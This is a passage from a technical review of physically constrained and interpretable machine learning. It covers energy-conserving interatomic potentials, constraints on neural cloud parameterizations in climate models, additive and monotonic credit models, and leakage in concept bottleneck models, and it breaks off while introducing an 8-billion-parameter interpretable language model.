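| Energy, all neighbours | Yes | Yes | Constant | 28 | 0.216 |
| Energy, 20 neighbours | Almost | No | Drifts | 41 | 0.413 |
| Direct, all neighbours | No | Yes | Drifts | 125 | 0.575 |
| Direct, 20 neighbours | No | No | Drifts most | 217 | 0.472 |

The second version drifts even though it computes its forces as gradients. Suppose the predicted energy jumps by 0.3 units when one atom replaces another among the nearest 20. The gradient on either side does not include the jump, so the forces don't slow the atoms to compensate, and the total energy rises by 0.3. If the atoms later swap back at a point where the jump is only 0.1, they return to their starting arrangement with 0.2 units of extra energy. The proof of energy conservation assumes that V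 has no jumps, but using only the nearest 20 atoms, a seemingly harmless shortcut, introduces them.

Rhodes and colleagues nevertheless argue that models do not have to be conservative to be accurate. Their direct models predict thermal conductivity far better than Orb-v2, which had an error of 1.732, and run about three to eight times faster than their conservative models. This supports their claim for properties that chemists can calculate from a limited number of force predictions, but not for long simulations at constant energy, for which they recommend the conservative models.

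They also report a simulation of an enzyme in water, with more than 20,000 atoms, in which direct forces kept the structure intact for over 700 picoseconds. But it used a thermostat that acts on each atom separately, the kind that hid most of the heating in the water tests. The simulation is good evidence that the enzyme model is robust, but not that it conserves energy.

Even the first version's guarantee has limits. If the learned energy is far too low when two atoms are unrealistically close, the atoms can rush together and gain a great deal of speed while the total energy stays constant. Orb-v3 therefore includes a formula, not learned from data, that makes atoms repel strongly at short distances. Finite time steps also prevent exact energy conservation, but with conservative forces and a suitable step size, the energy normally only fluctuates.

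### Clouds that could not exist

Climate models divide the atmosphere into cells much larger than most clouds, so they need approximate formulas for what happens inside each cell. Researchers have tried to replace these formulas with neural networks trained on more detailed simulations. The rest of the climate model still computes the winds and moves heat and water between cells.

In *Stable Machine-Learning Parameterization of Subgrid Processes in a Comprehensive Atmospheric Model*, Hu, Subramaniam and colleagues (2024) trained networks to replace the small cloud simulations that a climate model runs inside each column of air. Simple, fully connected networks crashed the climate model within three months. The model ran for a year with U-Nets, convolutional networks that compress a column and then restore its detail, but the temperature error grew to more than 10 degrees.

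The cause appeared to be clouds that could not exist. The U-Nets produced liquid cloud at heights where it is far too cold for liquid water, and ice cloud in the stratosphere. No such clouds occurred in the training data, so the networks had never learned to remove them. Hu and colleagues added two constraints:

- The network predicts only the total amount of cloud, and a formula divides it into liquid and ice according to the temperature. At or above 273.16 kelvin (0°C) it is all liquid, and at or below 253.16 kelvin it is all ice. In between, the liquid share rises in a straight line, so it is 25% at 258.16 kelvin.
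- At each step, the program deletes all cloud above the tropopause, the boundary between the lower atmosphere and the stratosphere.

With both constraints, the temperature error stayed at around 2 degrees during the first year, and the simulations ran for five years without significant drift. On single steps, the networks with and without the liquid–ice formula had similar overall scores, so a designer who looked only at those scores would have had little reason to add the formula, even though it greatly improved predictions of liquid cloud at cold heights.

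Both rules are approximations. The small cloud simulations use the liquid–ice formula exactly, but the network applies it to an average over many small cells. Suppose half of these cells are at 275.16 kelvin and half at 269.16, with equal amounts of cloud. The correct liquid shares are 100% and 80%, which average 90%, but applying the formula to the average temperature gives 95%. The second rule also deletes the rare real clouds from storms that break through the tropopause. Hu and colleagues introduced the two rules together in their simulations, so their results do not show how much each contributed.

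### Ten years in ICON

Sarauer, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations*, tested individual constraints in the climate model ICON. Their network replaces the formulas for cloud microphysics, the processes by which cloud droplets, ice, rain, snow and graupel (soft hail) form, grow and disappear. For each cell, it uses the pressure, the temperature and the amounts of six kinds of water, including vapour, to predict how fast the temperature and those amounts will change. Because nothing happens in 81% of cells, part of the network first classifies each cell as active or inactive, and the model sets all the changes to zero in inactive cells.

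The training data came from 12 days of a simulation with 5-kilometre cells, which the team averaged over 80-kilometre cells to match the climate model. They tested three constraints.

**Non-negative mass.** A cell cannot contain less than no rain. If m is the amount of one kind of water, r its predicted rate of change and Δt the time step, the network's final layers ensure that

m + rΔt ≥ 0

Without this constraint, simulations crashed within days, because negative amounts of water caused numerical instabilities. The team had already removed impossible changes from the training data, but the network still occasionally predicted slightly too large a loss of water. With the constraint, simulations ran for several years.

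**Limits on overshoot.** The second constraint keeps each predicted change within the range that occurred in the training data for similar atmospheric conditions. With both constraints, the simulation stayed stable for the full ten years. The constraints typically changed fewer than 0.1% of grid points in a given step, so they acted as safeguards against rare errors.

The third constraint kept the total amount of water in each cell the same during the microphysics step. If the network's predictions changed the total, the program spread the difference over all six kinds of water. The simulation remained stable, but clouds appeared at the wrong heights, so the team left this constraint out.

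### Why conserving water put clouds in the wrong place

The first constraint can create water when applied alone, which makes the third seem desirable. Suppose a cell holds 2 milligrams of cloud ice per kilogram of air, and the network predicts that 3 milligrams will turn into vapour. The first constraint limits the loss of ice to 2 milligrams, but if the vapour still increases by 3, the simulation has created 1 milligram of water. Conserving total water would prevent this.

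The original formulas do not conserve water in each cell either. Sarauer and colleagues explain that the formulas conserve it over a whole column of air, partly by removing rain and snow as they fall. If 3 units of rain fall from one cell into the cell below, the correct changes are −3 and +3. A constraint on each cell forces both totals to zero, so it puts 3 units of water back into the upper cell and takes 3 out of the lower one. It also spreads these corrections over all six kinds of water and gives the largest shares to the kinds that vary least. Some of the fallen rain can therefore return as cloud, which would explain the misplaced clouds.

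Although conservation of water is a true law, enforcing it within a single cell is a misspecified prior, because rain can enter and leave the cell. The constraint caused errors without making the simulation any more stable.

Leaving it out may also have made cloud cover less accurate. Average cloud cover was 68.5% in the stable model, compared with 63.5% in observations and 64.4% in ICON with its original formulas. Sarauer and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because a network that processes one cell at a time cannot learn to conserve water over a column. They do not claim that the network is more accurate than the original formulas, and it made the whole simulation about three times slower.

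### How much depended on the constraints?

The ICON experiments also varied the amount of training data and the size of the network. The team does not state that all these runs used the same constraints, though that seems likely.

| Training samples | Parameters | One-step score (R²) | Stable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 340,000 | 0.67 | 5 days |
| 1 million | 340,000 | 0.69 | 4 months |
| 5 million | 340,000 | 0.72 | 1.3 years |
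| 10 million | 340,000 | 0.73 | 6 years |
| 20 million | 340,000 | 0.74 | At least 10 years |
| 20 million | 7,000 | 0.68 | 2 months |
| 20 million | 87,000 | 0.71 | 2 years |

An R² of 1 would mean perfect predictions. Networks with slightly different R² scores differed enormously in stability. If all these networks had the constraints, then the constraints were not enough to ensure stability, and the network also had to be accurate enough to need them only rarely.

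The table gives only one duration per configuration, which may mislead because chance can matter a great deal. In *Crowdsourcing the Frontier*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) followed up a competition in which about 700 teams tried to predict single steps of the ClimSim dataset, produced by the climate model that Hu and colleagues had used. They took five architectures from the winning entries, added the earlier U-Net, and trained each in five configurations with three random seeds, which set the starting parameters. They then ran all 90 networks inside the climate model for up to five simulated years. Every network used the liquid–ice formula.

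| Configuration | Change from standard | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | Five architectures were stable; ConvNeXt drifted |
| Confidence loss | Network also predicts its own error | One run crashed in year four and one had lasting large errors |
| Difference loss | Training also scores differences between heights | One run crashed in year five |
| Multiple representations | Inputs scaled in three ways | Only two architectures ran without problems |
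| Extra inputs | Recent changes, large-scale conditions and latitude | Squeezeformer crashed within ten days; two of three runs of another architecture failed |

No architecture was reliably the best. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, drifted badly in the standard configuration but had the smallest temperature errors with the extra inputs. Those inputs improved the one-step scores of every architecture. Squeezeformer, which combines convolution with attention, had the best one-step scores, but the extra inputs made its simulations crash within ten days. Networks that differed only in their random seed had almost identical one-step scores, but some crashed while others ran to the end.

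Every network that Lin and colleagues tested included the formula, so their study cannot show how much it helped. Some networks became unstable despite having it. Almost all the stable networks shared similar errors, such as too little moisture in the tropics, which the formula evidently does not prevent. In all three climate studies, the researchers prescribed the sea surface temperature, which probably helps keep the simulated climate from drifting. Simulations with an ocean that responds to the atmosphere would be a harder test.

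### Which constraints can wait until run time?

The evidence is strongest for conservative, continuous forces and for non-negative mass, because the studies of these constraints compared simulations with and without them. The next table shows where each constraint acted.

| Constraint | Where it acted | Effect on long simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Forces as the gradient of an energy | Architecture | Prevented heating |
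| No limit on the number of neighbours | Architecture | Removed the remaining energy drift |
| Conservative correction every eighth step | Run time, using a network with both outputs | Prevented heating |
| Non-negative mass | Filter on training data, and final layers | Prevented crashes within days |
| Limits on overshoot | Final layers | Extended stability from several years to ten |
| Liquid–ice formula | Architecture | Reduced drift, together with the next rule |
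| No cloud above the tropopause | Run time only | Reduced drift, together with the formula |
| Water conserved in each cell | Correction to the predicted changes | Stable, but misplaced the clouds |

It hardly matters whether the climate constraints are applied inside the network or afterwards. A program can detect negative rainfall or a cloud in the stratosphere from a single state, and can then correct it. Hu and colleagues note that deleting the clouds inside the network would be equivalent to deleting them afterwards.

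By contrast, a single prediction cannot show whether forces are conservative, because any single set of forces is consistent with some energy function. When forces are not conservative, the error is in how the forces at different positions relate to one another, so a projection layer that processes one output at a time cannot fix it. The thermostats failed because they corrected the temperature but not the forces. The run-time correction that worked used a second set of forces that were already conservative.

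"Physical law" also describes only part of what helped in the climate models. The limits on overshoot are a rule against going beyond the range of the training data, not a physical law. They could become harmful in a warmer climate, where changes outside that range may be correct. Conservation laws are hard to build in unless the network has data on everything that flows in or out. The ICON network gets no data on the rain arriving from the cell above. Lin and colleagues report a similar obstacle to conserving energy exactly in ClimSim, because the dataset does not record the radiation entering and leaving at the top of the atmosphere.

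## Can additive and monotonic models be checked without losing accuracy?

A molecular model with conservative forces always conserves energy, but a chemist cannot tell from its parameters why it predicts a particular force. A bank may have to explain why it refused a loan. Chen and Ye (2022) report in *Monotonic Neural Additive Models* that the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had confirmed that lenders who use machine learning must still give applicants a detailed reason for a refusal. One response is to use a model simple enough that a person can follow its arithmetic.

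### A sum of curves

A generalised additive model (GAM) gives each feature, meaning each column of a data table, its own curve and adds up the results:

score = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here β is a constant. If the model predicts a number, such as a house price, the score is the prediction. For a yes-or-no outcome, a fixed formula, usually 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns the score into a probability. The curves can have any shape. If they are all straight lines, the model is ordinary linear or logistic regression.

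Suppose a lender predicts default from three features, with β = −2 and these curves:

| Feature | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|
| Yearly income | Under 20,000: +0.6. From 20,000 to 50,000: 0. Over 50,000: −0.5 |
| Late payments in two years | None: −0.3. One: +0.4. Two or more: +1.1 |
| Share of income spent on debt | Under 30%: −0.2. From 30% to 50%: +0.3. Over 50%: +0.9 |

An applicant who earns 35,000, has paid late twice and spends 40% of her income on debt scores −2 + 0 + 1.1 + 0.3 = −0.6, which is a 35% risk of default. With no late payments she would score −2.0, a risk of 12%. The lender can tell her exactly how much the late payments mattered because the model calculates her score by adding a separate term for each feature. With a black-box model, the lender would need another method, such as LIME or SHAP, to estimate each feature's contribution. *Pushing the Boundaries of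 Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025) warns that such estimates can mislead.

The contributions add up in the score, not in the probability. Two late payments instead of none always add 1.4 to the score, which multiplies the odds of default by about 4. This raises the risk from 5% to 17% for someone who earns over 50,000 and has little debt, but it would raise a 12% risk to 35%. The features also have to mean something to the reader. A curve for a single pixel would explain nothing, which is one reason some image models use named concepts instead.

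### Fitting the curves

An explainable boosting machine (EBM), a method from Microsoft Research, starts with a flat curve for every feature. It fits a small decision tree to the model's current errors using only the first feature, and adds a fraction of the tree's output to that feature's curve. It then does the same for the next feature, and cycles through all the features many times. The sum of trees on a single feature is a step function, so the program can store each finished curve as a lookup table. It also repeats this process on different subsamples of the data and averages the curves.

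A neural additive model (NAM) gives each feature its own small neural network and trains the networks together. The curve it learns for each feature is usually smooth. Chen and Ye's networks have only two hidden units per feature.

### What a sum of curves cannot express

Suppose a bank wants to detect stolen cards by comparing the location of the card with that of its owner's phone. If both are at home or both are abroad, the payment is normal. If only one is abroad, it is suspicious. This pattern is called exclusive-or. Let x₁ be 1 if the card is abroad, let x₂ be 1 if the phone is, and let s be the score. Whatever the curves are,

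s(0, 0) + s(1, 1) = s(0, 1) + s(1, 0)

because both sides equal 2β + f₁(0) + f₁(1) + f₂(0) + f₂(1). To separate the two kinds of payment, both scores on the right would have to be above some threshold and both on the left below it. The right side would then be larger than the left, which is impossible.

A GA2M is a GAM with extra terms for pairs of features. Here the single term

f₁₂(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂

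is enough, because it is 1 when exactly one of the two is abroad and 0 otherwise. An auditor can read a pairwise term as a table or a coloured map. However, 28 features form 378 pairs and 276 features form 37,950, so a readable GA2M can use only a few of them. An EBM adds the pairs that most reduce its remaining error. Pairwise terms also have limits of their own. A pattern that depends on whether an odd number of three switches are on needs a term for all three.

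### Correlated features

If every applicant in a dataset spends exactly what they earn, a score that rises by 2 points per thousand of pay fits the data as well as one that rises by 2 points per thousand of spending. So does a score that adds 5 points per thousand of pay and subtracts 3 per thousand of spending. In general, when two features are always equal in the data, adding any function h to one feature's curve and subtracting it from the other's doesn't change any prediction on that data.

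All three models are fully transparent, but spending has no effect on the score in the first, raises it in the second and lowers it in the third. For a new applicant who earns 4,000 and spends 3,000, they give scores of 8, 6 and 11. Real features are rarely identical, but strongly correlated ones leave almost as much freedom in how a model weights them.

Liyanage and Thayasivam state that fitting one feature at a time, as an EBM does, effectively mitigates the problem. It probably prevents large opposing curves like those in the third model, because the small alternating steps tend to split an effect between the two features. But this split results from the fitting method, so it doesn't show which feature matters.

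This weakens audits for discrimination too. Liyanage and Thayasivam trained an EBM on US census data to predict who earns more than $50,000, and sex was its fourth most important feature. When they chose the training settings with a penalty on unequal predictions for men and women, sex fell to tenth place and accuracy hardly changed. They conclude that the model relied less on sex, but the ranking alone can't establish this, because the data also record whether a person is a husband or a wife, and that feature's curve can carry the same information.

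### Three routes to monotonicity

A model is monotonic in a feature if its output never falls when that feature rises and the others stay the same. For a feature such as late payments, a lender may want the opposite, a credit score that never rises as late payments increase.

Monotonicity is easy to check in an additive model. In an EBM without pairwise terms, an auditor only has to compare neighbouring entries in the feature's lookup table. In an ordinary network, the effect of one feature depends on the others, so plots of single features can mislead. Suppose a network scores an applicant with features (1, 1) at 3, (0, 1) or (1, 0) at 2, and (0, 0) at 4. With the other feature fixed at 1, each feature's plot rises from 2 to 3, yet an applicant who is worse on both features scores 4. An additive model with the same first three scores would have to score (0, 0) at 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. *Certified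 Monotonic Neural Networks* found a hidden violation of this kind in a network trained on criminal records.

Ordinary networks often violate monotonicity. *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* reports that up to 98% of data points, depending on the dataset, had a counterexample, meaning another input that differed only in a monotonic feature, where the network scored the two in the wrong order.

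There are three main ways to make a neural network monotonic. To compare them, take a score that rises by 2 points for the first thousand of savings and by 1 point for each further thousand:

f(x) = 2 max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

**Non-negative weights.** If a network has no negative weights and its activation functions never decrease, its output never decreases as an input rises. This is guaranteed by construction if the network computes its weights with a formula that cannot give negative values. But with the common ReLU activation, max(0, z), such a network is always convex, like the input-convex network in Manek and Kolter's model. It therefore cannot represent the savings score, whose slope drops from 2 to 1. The monotonic splines of Krasnov and colleagues avoid this limit because a rising spline can flatten.

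**A Lipschitz bound plus a linear term.** Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023), in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, start with a network g whose output changes by at most λ times the total change in its inputs:

|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ λ(|x₁ − y₁| + … + |xₚ − yₚ|)

They then add λ times each feature that should have a rising effect:

f(x) = g(x) + λ · (sum of the monotonic features)

If one of those features rises by t and the rest stay the same, the linear term rises by exactly λt and g falls by at most λt, so f cannot fall. Wherever g has a slope, that slope lies between −λ and λ, so the slope of f lies between 0 and 2λ. With λ = 1, the savings score fits within this range because its slopes are 0, 2 and 1.

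Measuring the change in the inputs as a sum matters because, with ordinary straight-line distance, g could not have a slope of −1 in two monotonic features at once, since the vector (−1, −1) has a length of 1.41. The model could then never ignore both features together. Rescaling the network's weights enforces the bound, so this is also a guarantee by construction. The method requires an activation function that does not flatten the signal, and Nolte and colleagues use one that sorts small groups of numbers.

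The LHCb experiment at CERN uses this network to decide in real time which particle collisions to keep. The physicists want the network to give higher scores to particles that travelled further before decaying, but an unconstrained network rejected some of those that had travelled furthest. In a simplified two-feature version of the task, monotonic models fixed this but lost a few per cent of the wanted particles overall.

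A trained ReLU network can be certified as monotonic by checking that its lowest slope is at least zero. In a two-layer network, each unit is either on (z = 1) or off (z = 0), and the slope is a weighted sum of these values. For the savings score, the slope is 2z₁ − z₂. It would be −1 if only the second unit were on, but no input produces this combination, because the second unit is on only when x is above 1 and the first is on whenever x is above 0. A solver finds the lowest slope among the combinations that some input can produce. This method accepts networks that a check of the weights' signs would reject. In one certified network, 43% of the paths from the monotonic inputs to the output had a negative effect.

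The certificate covers only the parameters that the solver checked, so it is not a guarantee by construction. Checking took less than four seconds with 100 neurons in the first layer, but exact solutions become impractical at around 1,000. For deeper networks, the solver checks two layers at a time, so it can reject a monotonic network.

The table gives accuracy on two tasks: predicting whether people arrested in Florida would reoffend within two years, and predicting loan defaults.

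| Method | By construction? | Reoffending | Loan default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative weights | Yes | 67.3% | 65.1% |
| Certification after training | No | 68.8% | 65.2% |
| Lipschitz bound plus linear term | Yes | 69.3% | 65.4% |

Nolte and colleagues' network for the first task had only 37 parameters, against 23,112 for the certified one. The 0.5-point difference in accuracy is small, about six of the 1,235 people in the test set. These tables have no unconstrained network, so they don't show how monotonicity itself affects accuracy. *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* measures this effect for the run-time filter described earlier. Making fuel-economy predictions monotonic in three features raised the mean squared error from 9.33 to 9.63, an increase far smaller than the variation between test splits. Accuracy did not change on two classification tasks.

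### When paying later improves the score

Chen and Ye studied about 30,000 credit-card holders in Taiwan, 22% of whom defaulted, and about 121,000 borrowers from a Kaggle competition, 7% of whom defaulted. In the Taiwan data, the default rate rises with the length of the latest payment delay up to three months, but is lower at four. Chen and Ye suggest that debt collectors recover some of the longest-overdue debts, and that the riskiest people are missing from the data because they could not get credit. An unconstrained NAM learned this drop. Its curve for the latest month fell beyond a delay of two months, and its curves for two earlier months fell more sharply, so it could rate a customer as safer for being further behind on payments.

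In the Kaggle data, each curve rose as it should, but the NAM wrongly penalized a shorter delay more than a longer one. One feature counts payments that were 30 to 59 days late, and another counts those 60 to 89 days late. If the shorter delay adds 0.5 to the risk score and the longer one adds 0.4, a borrower who is already 30 days late gets a better score by waiting until day 60 to pay.

Chen and Ye therefore required the curve for the longer delay to be at least as steep as the one for the shorter delay. They checked the slopes at equally spaced points and raised a penalty until the violations disappeared. This is cheap in an additive model. With 100 points for each of ten features, it takes 1,000 checks, whereas a grid over every combination of the features would need 10²⁰. But the curves could still break the rule between points. A designer could guarantee it by construction by setting

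f(longer delay) = f(shorter delay) + h

for the same number of late payments, and building both parts on the right so that they never fall.

The next table gives the AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. Random guessing gives 0.5.

| Model | Taiwan | Kaggle |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.736 | 0.779 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.789 | 0.800 |
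| NAM | 0.789 | 0.800 |
| Monotonic NAM | 0.792 | 0.800 |

Additivity and monotonicity did not reduce accuracy here, but leaving out the borrower's age, to avoid discrimination, lowered the ordinary network's score by 0.011 on the Kaggle data. That network had only two hidden units, so it was a weak baseline. The monotonicity constraint also only partly corrected the Taiwan model. The curve for the latest month's payment delay no longer fell beyond two months but stayed almost flat, so the model still treated a four-month delay much like a two-month one. Chen and Ye expect the monotonic model to do better on customers unlike those in the data, but they did not test this.

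### How much accuracy does additivity cost?

Gradient-boosted tree models, such as XGBoost, are a stronger baseline. They add up many small decision trees that can combine features freely. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that these models generally beat deep networks on tabular data, and that GAMs lose accuracy when the outcome depends mainly on combinations of many features.

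EBMs are a good choice to represent the readable models. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets. On regression tasks, where the model predicts a number, the best methods were EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula.

Kruschel and colleagues (2025) compared seven additive models with five black boxes, including XGBoost, on ten classification and ten regression datasets. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result as "competitive accuracy", which does not specify how large the differences were. *FlagGAM* (Zhao and Welsch, 2026) gives the AUROC on six datasets, averaged over 1,000 random splits. Its EBM had no pairwise terms.

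| Dataset | Logistic regression | EBM, single curves | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.836 | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.866 |
| Breast cancer | 0.985 | 0.991 | 0.986 | 0.992 |
| Heart disease | 0.865 | 0.895 | 0.891 | 0.908 |
| German credit | 0.758 | 0.792 | 0.785 | 0.815 |
| Census income | 0.903 | 0.921 | 0.918 | 0.928 |
| Bank marketing | 0.784 | 0.807 | 0.811 | 0.821 |

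XGBoost beat the EBM on all six datasets, by between 0.001 and 0.023. The average gap was about 0.012, roughly half the EBM's gain over logistic regression. So pure additivity reduces performance slightly but consistently, and the gap was largest on a credit dataset.

Pairwise terms, which EBMs normally include, may remove much of the accuracy loss. Liyanage and Thayasivam quote figures from the EBM software's documentation, in which an EBM scored 0.928 on the census data and XGBoost scored 0.927. Both scored 0.981 on card fraud. On heart disease, the EBM scored 0.898 and XGBoost 0.851, but XGBoost's score is far below the 0.908 that Zhao and Welsch report for a dataset of the same name. Differences in set-up can evidently matter more than the choice of model.

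Dimitriadis and colleagues tested a GA2M built from smooth splines on TALENT, a collection of 300 datasets. It ranked 11th of 29 models on regression and 7th of 32 on classification. They say it does this without sacrificing interpretability, but it includes every pair of features, which gives 190 surfaces for a table with 20 columns. A version with only single-feature curves did worse in their trials.

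### Gaps in the training data

The rule that prevents an additive model from learning exclusive-or can help it predict unfamiliar combinations of inputs. Suppose the training data give s(0, 0) = 1, s(5, 0) = 3 and s(0, 5) = 4, but contain nothing near (5, 5). An additive model predicts s(5, 5) = 3 + 4 − 1 = 6, which is correct if the true function is additive. Exclusive-or is not additive, so the same calculation gives 1 + 1 − 0 = 2 for the input (1, 1), where the correct answer is 0.

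Dimitriadis and colleagues tested this on 40 regression datasets, comparing their GA2M with LightGBM, another gradient-boosted tree model. For each dataset, they used a search algorithm to look for a region inside the data that a simple model could not predict from the rest. They trained both models without that region, then tested them on it. They measured accuracy with R², which is 0 for a model that always predicts the average and negative for a worse one.

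On the 22 retained datasets, the GA2M's R² fell by 0.247 less than LightGBM's on average (95% confidence interval 0.048 to 0.488). The GA2M had the smaller drop on 18 of them. Two datasets, on laptop prices and treasury rates, account for over 60% of the total difference, and the median difference is about 0.12.

They left out 13 datasets on which both models had an R² below zero, which removed the GA2M's worst failures. On one dataset about computer activity, its R² was −111 and LightGBM's was −5.7, and on a related one the figures were −232 and −5.5. Adding only the first of these would turn the GA2M's average advantage of 0.247 into a disadvantage of more than 4. The GA2M usually predicted better across a gap in the data, but its errors could be much larger when it failed. A likely reason is that LightGBM's predictions stay close to the range of outcomes in the training data, while products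 of splines can go far outside it.

### Tabular foundation models

TabPFN is a transformer trained in advance on synthetic tables. Given a table of examples, it predicts the outcomes for new rows without further training. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) ranked it against five other models, with 1 as the best rank, on regression datasets with fewer than 2,000 rows and 10 features.

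| Model | Average rank by absolute error |
|---|---|
| TabPFN | 1.63 |
| EBM with four interaction terms | 2.26 |
| XGBoost | 3.30 |
| Linear regression | 4.33 |
| PyGAM with the same four terms | 4.65 |
| Single decision tree | 4.78 |

The EBM beat XGBoost but not TabPFN, so on small tables, matching gradient-boosted trees no longer shows that a readable model loses no accuracy. The gap between the EBM and TabPFN could be trivial or serious, because ranks do not measure its size. PyGAM, a spline-based GAM, ranked below linear regression even though it had the same interaction terms as the EBM, so the fitting method matters as well as the additive form. The later TabPFN-2.5 accepts up to 50,000 rows, but these rankings do not cover tables of that size.

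Jia and colleagues used TabPFN to choose the EBM's interaction terms. They fitted TabPFN to each dataset, estimated which combinations of up to three features most affected its predictions, and gave the most frequent ones to the EBM. The finished EBM runs without TabPFN, and an auditor can still read every term, though a term with three features is harder to plot. A lender could use the same approach to measure how much accuracy it loses on its own data by using a readable model. If TabPFN is clearly more accurate than the EBM, the EBM may be missing an interaction, which the lender can add before comparing the two again.

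## Does routing a model through named concepts reveal its reasons?

Unlike the columns of a data table, the pixels of an image have no names. A concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, first converts the pixels into values for concepts that people have named, then predicts from those values alone. In principle, a person can read the model's reasons from these values and correct any that are wrong.

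### A bird classifier

Suppose a model identifies birds from photographs using three concepts: a hooked bill (h), webbed feet (w) and black plumage (b). One network looks at the photograph and gives each concept a value between 0 and 1. A second model, often a simple weighted sum, turns these values into a score for each species:

cormorant = h + 3w + b
crow = 3b

In another photograph, long grass hides a cormorant's feet. The first network outputs h = 0.9, w = 0.1 and b = 0.95, so the cormorant scores 2.15, the crow scores 2.85, and the model predicts "crow". A birdwatcher can see from the concept layer that the model missed the webbed feet, and can set w to 1. The cormorant's score rises to 4.85 and the prediction changes. This correction is called a concept intervention. An ordinary image network has no number labelled "webbed feet" to correct.

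### Three ways to train it

Training requires photographs labelled with both the species and the concepts. There are three common procedures.

- In independent training, the first network learns to predict the concepts, and the species model learns separately from the true concept labels. The two meet only when the finished model runs.
- In sequential training, the first network again learns the concepts alone, but the species model then learns from that network's outputs, mistakes included.
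- In joint training, both parts learn together, and the loss adds the species error to a weighted concept error.

The designer also chooses between soft and hard concepts. A soft concept passes on a value such as 0.95, while a hard one rounds it to 0 or 1. Soft values preserve the network's uncertainty, but they can also carry information unrelated to the concept.

### How a decimal can carry the answer

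American crows and fish crows look almost identical, and birdwatchers usually tell them apart by their calls. Their labels for all three concepts are the same. Suppose, however, that most of the fish crows in the training photographs are near water. Joint training could make the first network output b = 0.98 for crows on land and b = 0.92 for crows near water. The species model then only has to compute

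100(b − 0.95)

which is +3 for the first group and −3 for the second. Converted to probabilities in the usual way, these scores give the right species a 95% chance whenever the background fits the pattern. Both values of b round to 1, so the concept predictions look perfect. The model's stated reason is black plumage, but the water decided the answer. This is leakage: information reaches the prediction through the concept layer although the named concepts do not express it.

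Joint training rewards a model for encoding the species in the decimals of its concept values. If the two species are equally common, a model that cannot tell them apart has a species loss of at least 0.69 per photograph. With the code in the decimals, the species loss falls to about 0.05 and the concept loss rises by about the same amount. A larger weight on the concept loss does not remove the incentive, because concept values of 0.999 and 0.998, with a multiplier of 6,000 instead of 100, distinguish the species equally well at a concept loss of only 0.0015.

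Sequential training does not reward the first network for encoding the water. But if reflections slightly lower that network's confidence about the plumage, the species model can still learn to use the difference. Independent training prevents this because the species model is trained only with b = 1 for both crows, so it cannot separate them.

Hard concepts leave much less room for leakage, since three of them allow only eight combinations, but they don't eliminate it. If the first network wrongly labels crows near water as having webbed feet, that label carries information about the water.

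### Correcting concepts as a test

Interventions can also expose leakage. In the leaking model, setting b to its true value of 1 gives a score of +5 for every crow, so the model now labels every crow an American crow, including the fish crows it had identified correctly. If accuracy falls when a person corrects every concept, the model's own values must have contained useful information that the true values lack, unless the drop comes from giving the species model values outside its training range. The tester has to rule this out, because a species model trained only on values between 0.4 and 0.6 may give too much weight to a 0 or a 1, even if its training values represented only the named concepts.

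Passing the test proves much less. A more flexible species model could use the rounded value of b as the concept and the remaining decimals as the code. When a person enters exactly 1, there are no remaining decimals, so the model responds to every correction as its designer hoped. When nobody intervenes, it uses the code again.

The tester also needs to correct all the concepts, because correcting only some of them can make a prediction worse, even when the corrections are true and there is no leakage. Suppose the first network outputs h = 0.9, w = 0.2 and b = 0.1 for another cormorant, although the bird has webbed feet and black plumage. The cormorant scores 1.6 and the crow 0.3, so the answer is right because the two errors cancel out. If the birdwatcher corrects only the plumage, the scores become 2.5 and 3, and the model predicts "crow". Correcting the feet as well restores the right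 answer.

### Is there a bottleneck at all?

Despite the name "bottleneck", the standard architecture routes predictions through the concept layer without limiting what information that layer carries. The concept loss requires b to predict black plumage, but allows b to contain other information too. In a true bottleneck, b would provide no further information about a photograph once the bird's real plumage was known. Nothing in the architecture or the loss enforces this, so the standard design permits leakage.

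The main defence of leakage is that concept lists are usually incomplete. A model that used only the three concepts could not tell the two crows apart and would be right only half the time, a failure known as approximation error. Leakage looks benign if it supplies the missing information while the named concepts keep their meanings and still respond to correction.

That is a good argument for someone who only wants accurate predictions. An auditor should be harder to persuade, because the decimals of b look the same whether they encode a useful detail of the bird or a photographer's watermark. It is better to put the missing information in a separate channel. Ismail and colleagues did this for generative models in 2024 by adding a set of unnamed concepts beside the named ones. An auditor still cannot interpret the unnamed concepts, but can measure how much information passes through them.

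### A language model with 33,732 named concepts

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters. The researchers work at Guide Labs, which developed the model, so the results in this part and the next are the developer's own. Steerling learns by filling in hidden tokens and writes text in blocks of 64 tokens.

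No suitable list of concepts existed, so the team generated one. A language model tagged 44 million short passages, producing 14 million distinct tags. The team grouped similar tags, had the language model name each group, and merged near-duplicates. The final vocabulary has 33,732 entries, including about 80 for tone and 38 for references to demographic groups. Science accounts for 38% of the vocabulary and medicine for 8%.

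Nine people then tried to name a sample of 100 concepts from the words most typical of each. They found a clearly recognisable concept in 55% of their attempts and rated 17% as incoherent. In a blind comparison of names for 34 concepts, raters scored the generated names 3.98 out of 5 for fit and names written by other people 3.50. The generated names therefore summarise the passages behind them reasonably well, but these results don't show whether Steerling's internal values carry the same meanings.

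At each token, the transformer produces a vector h, which an ordinary model would use directly to score every possible token. Steerling splits it into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

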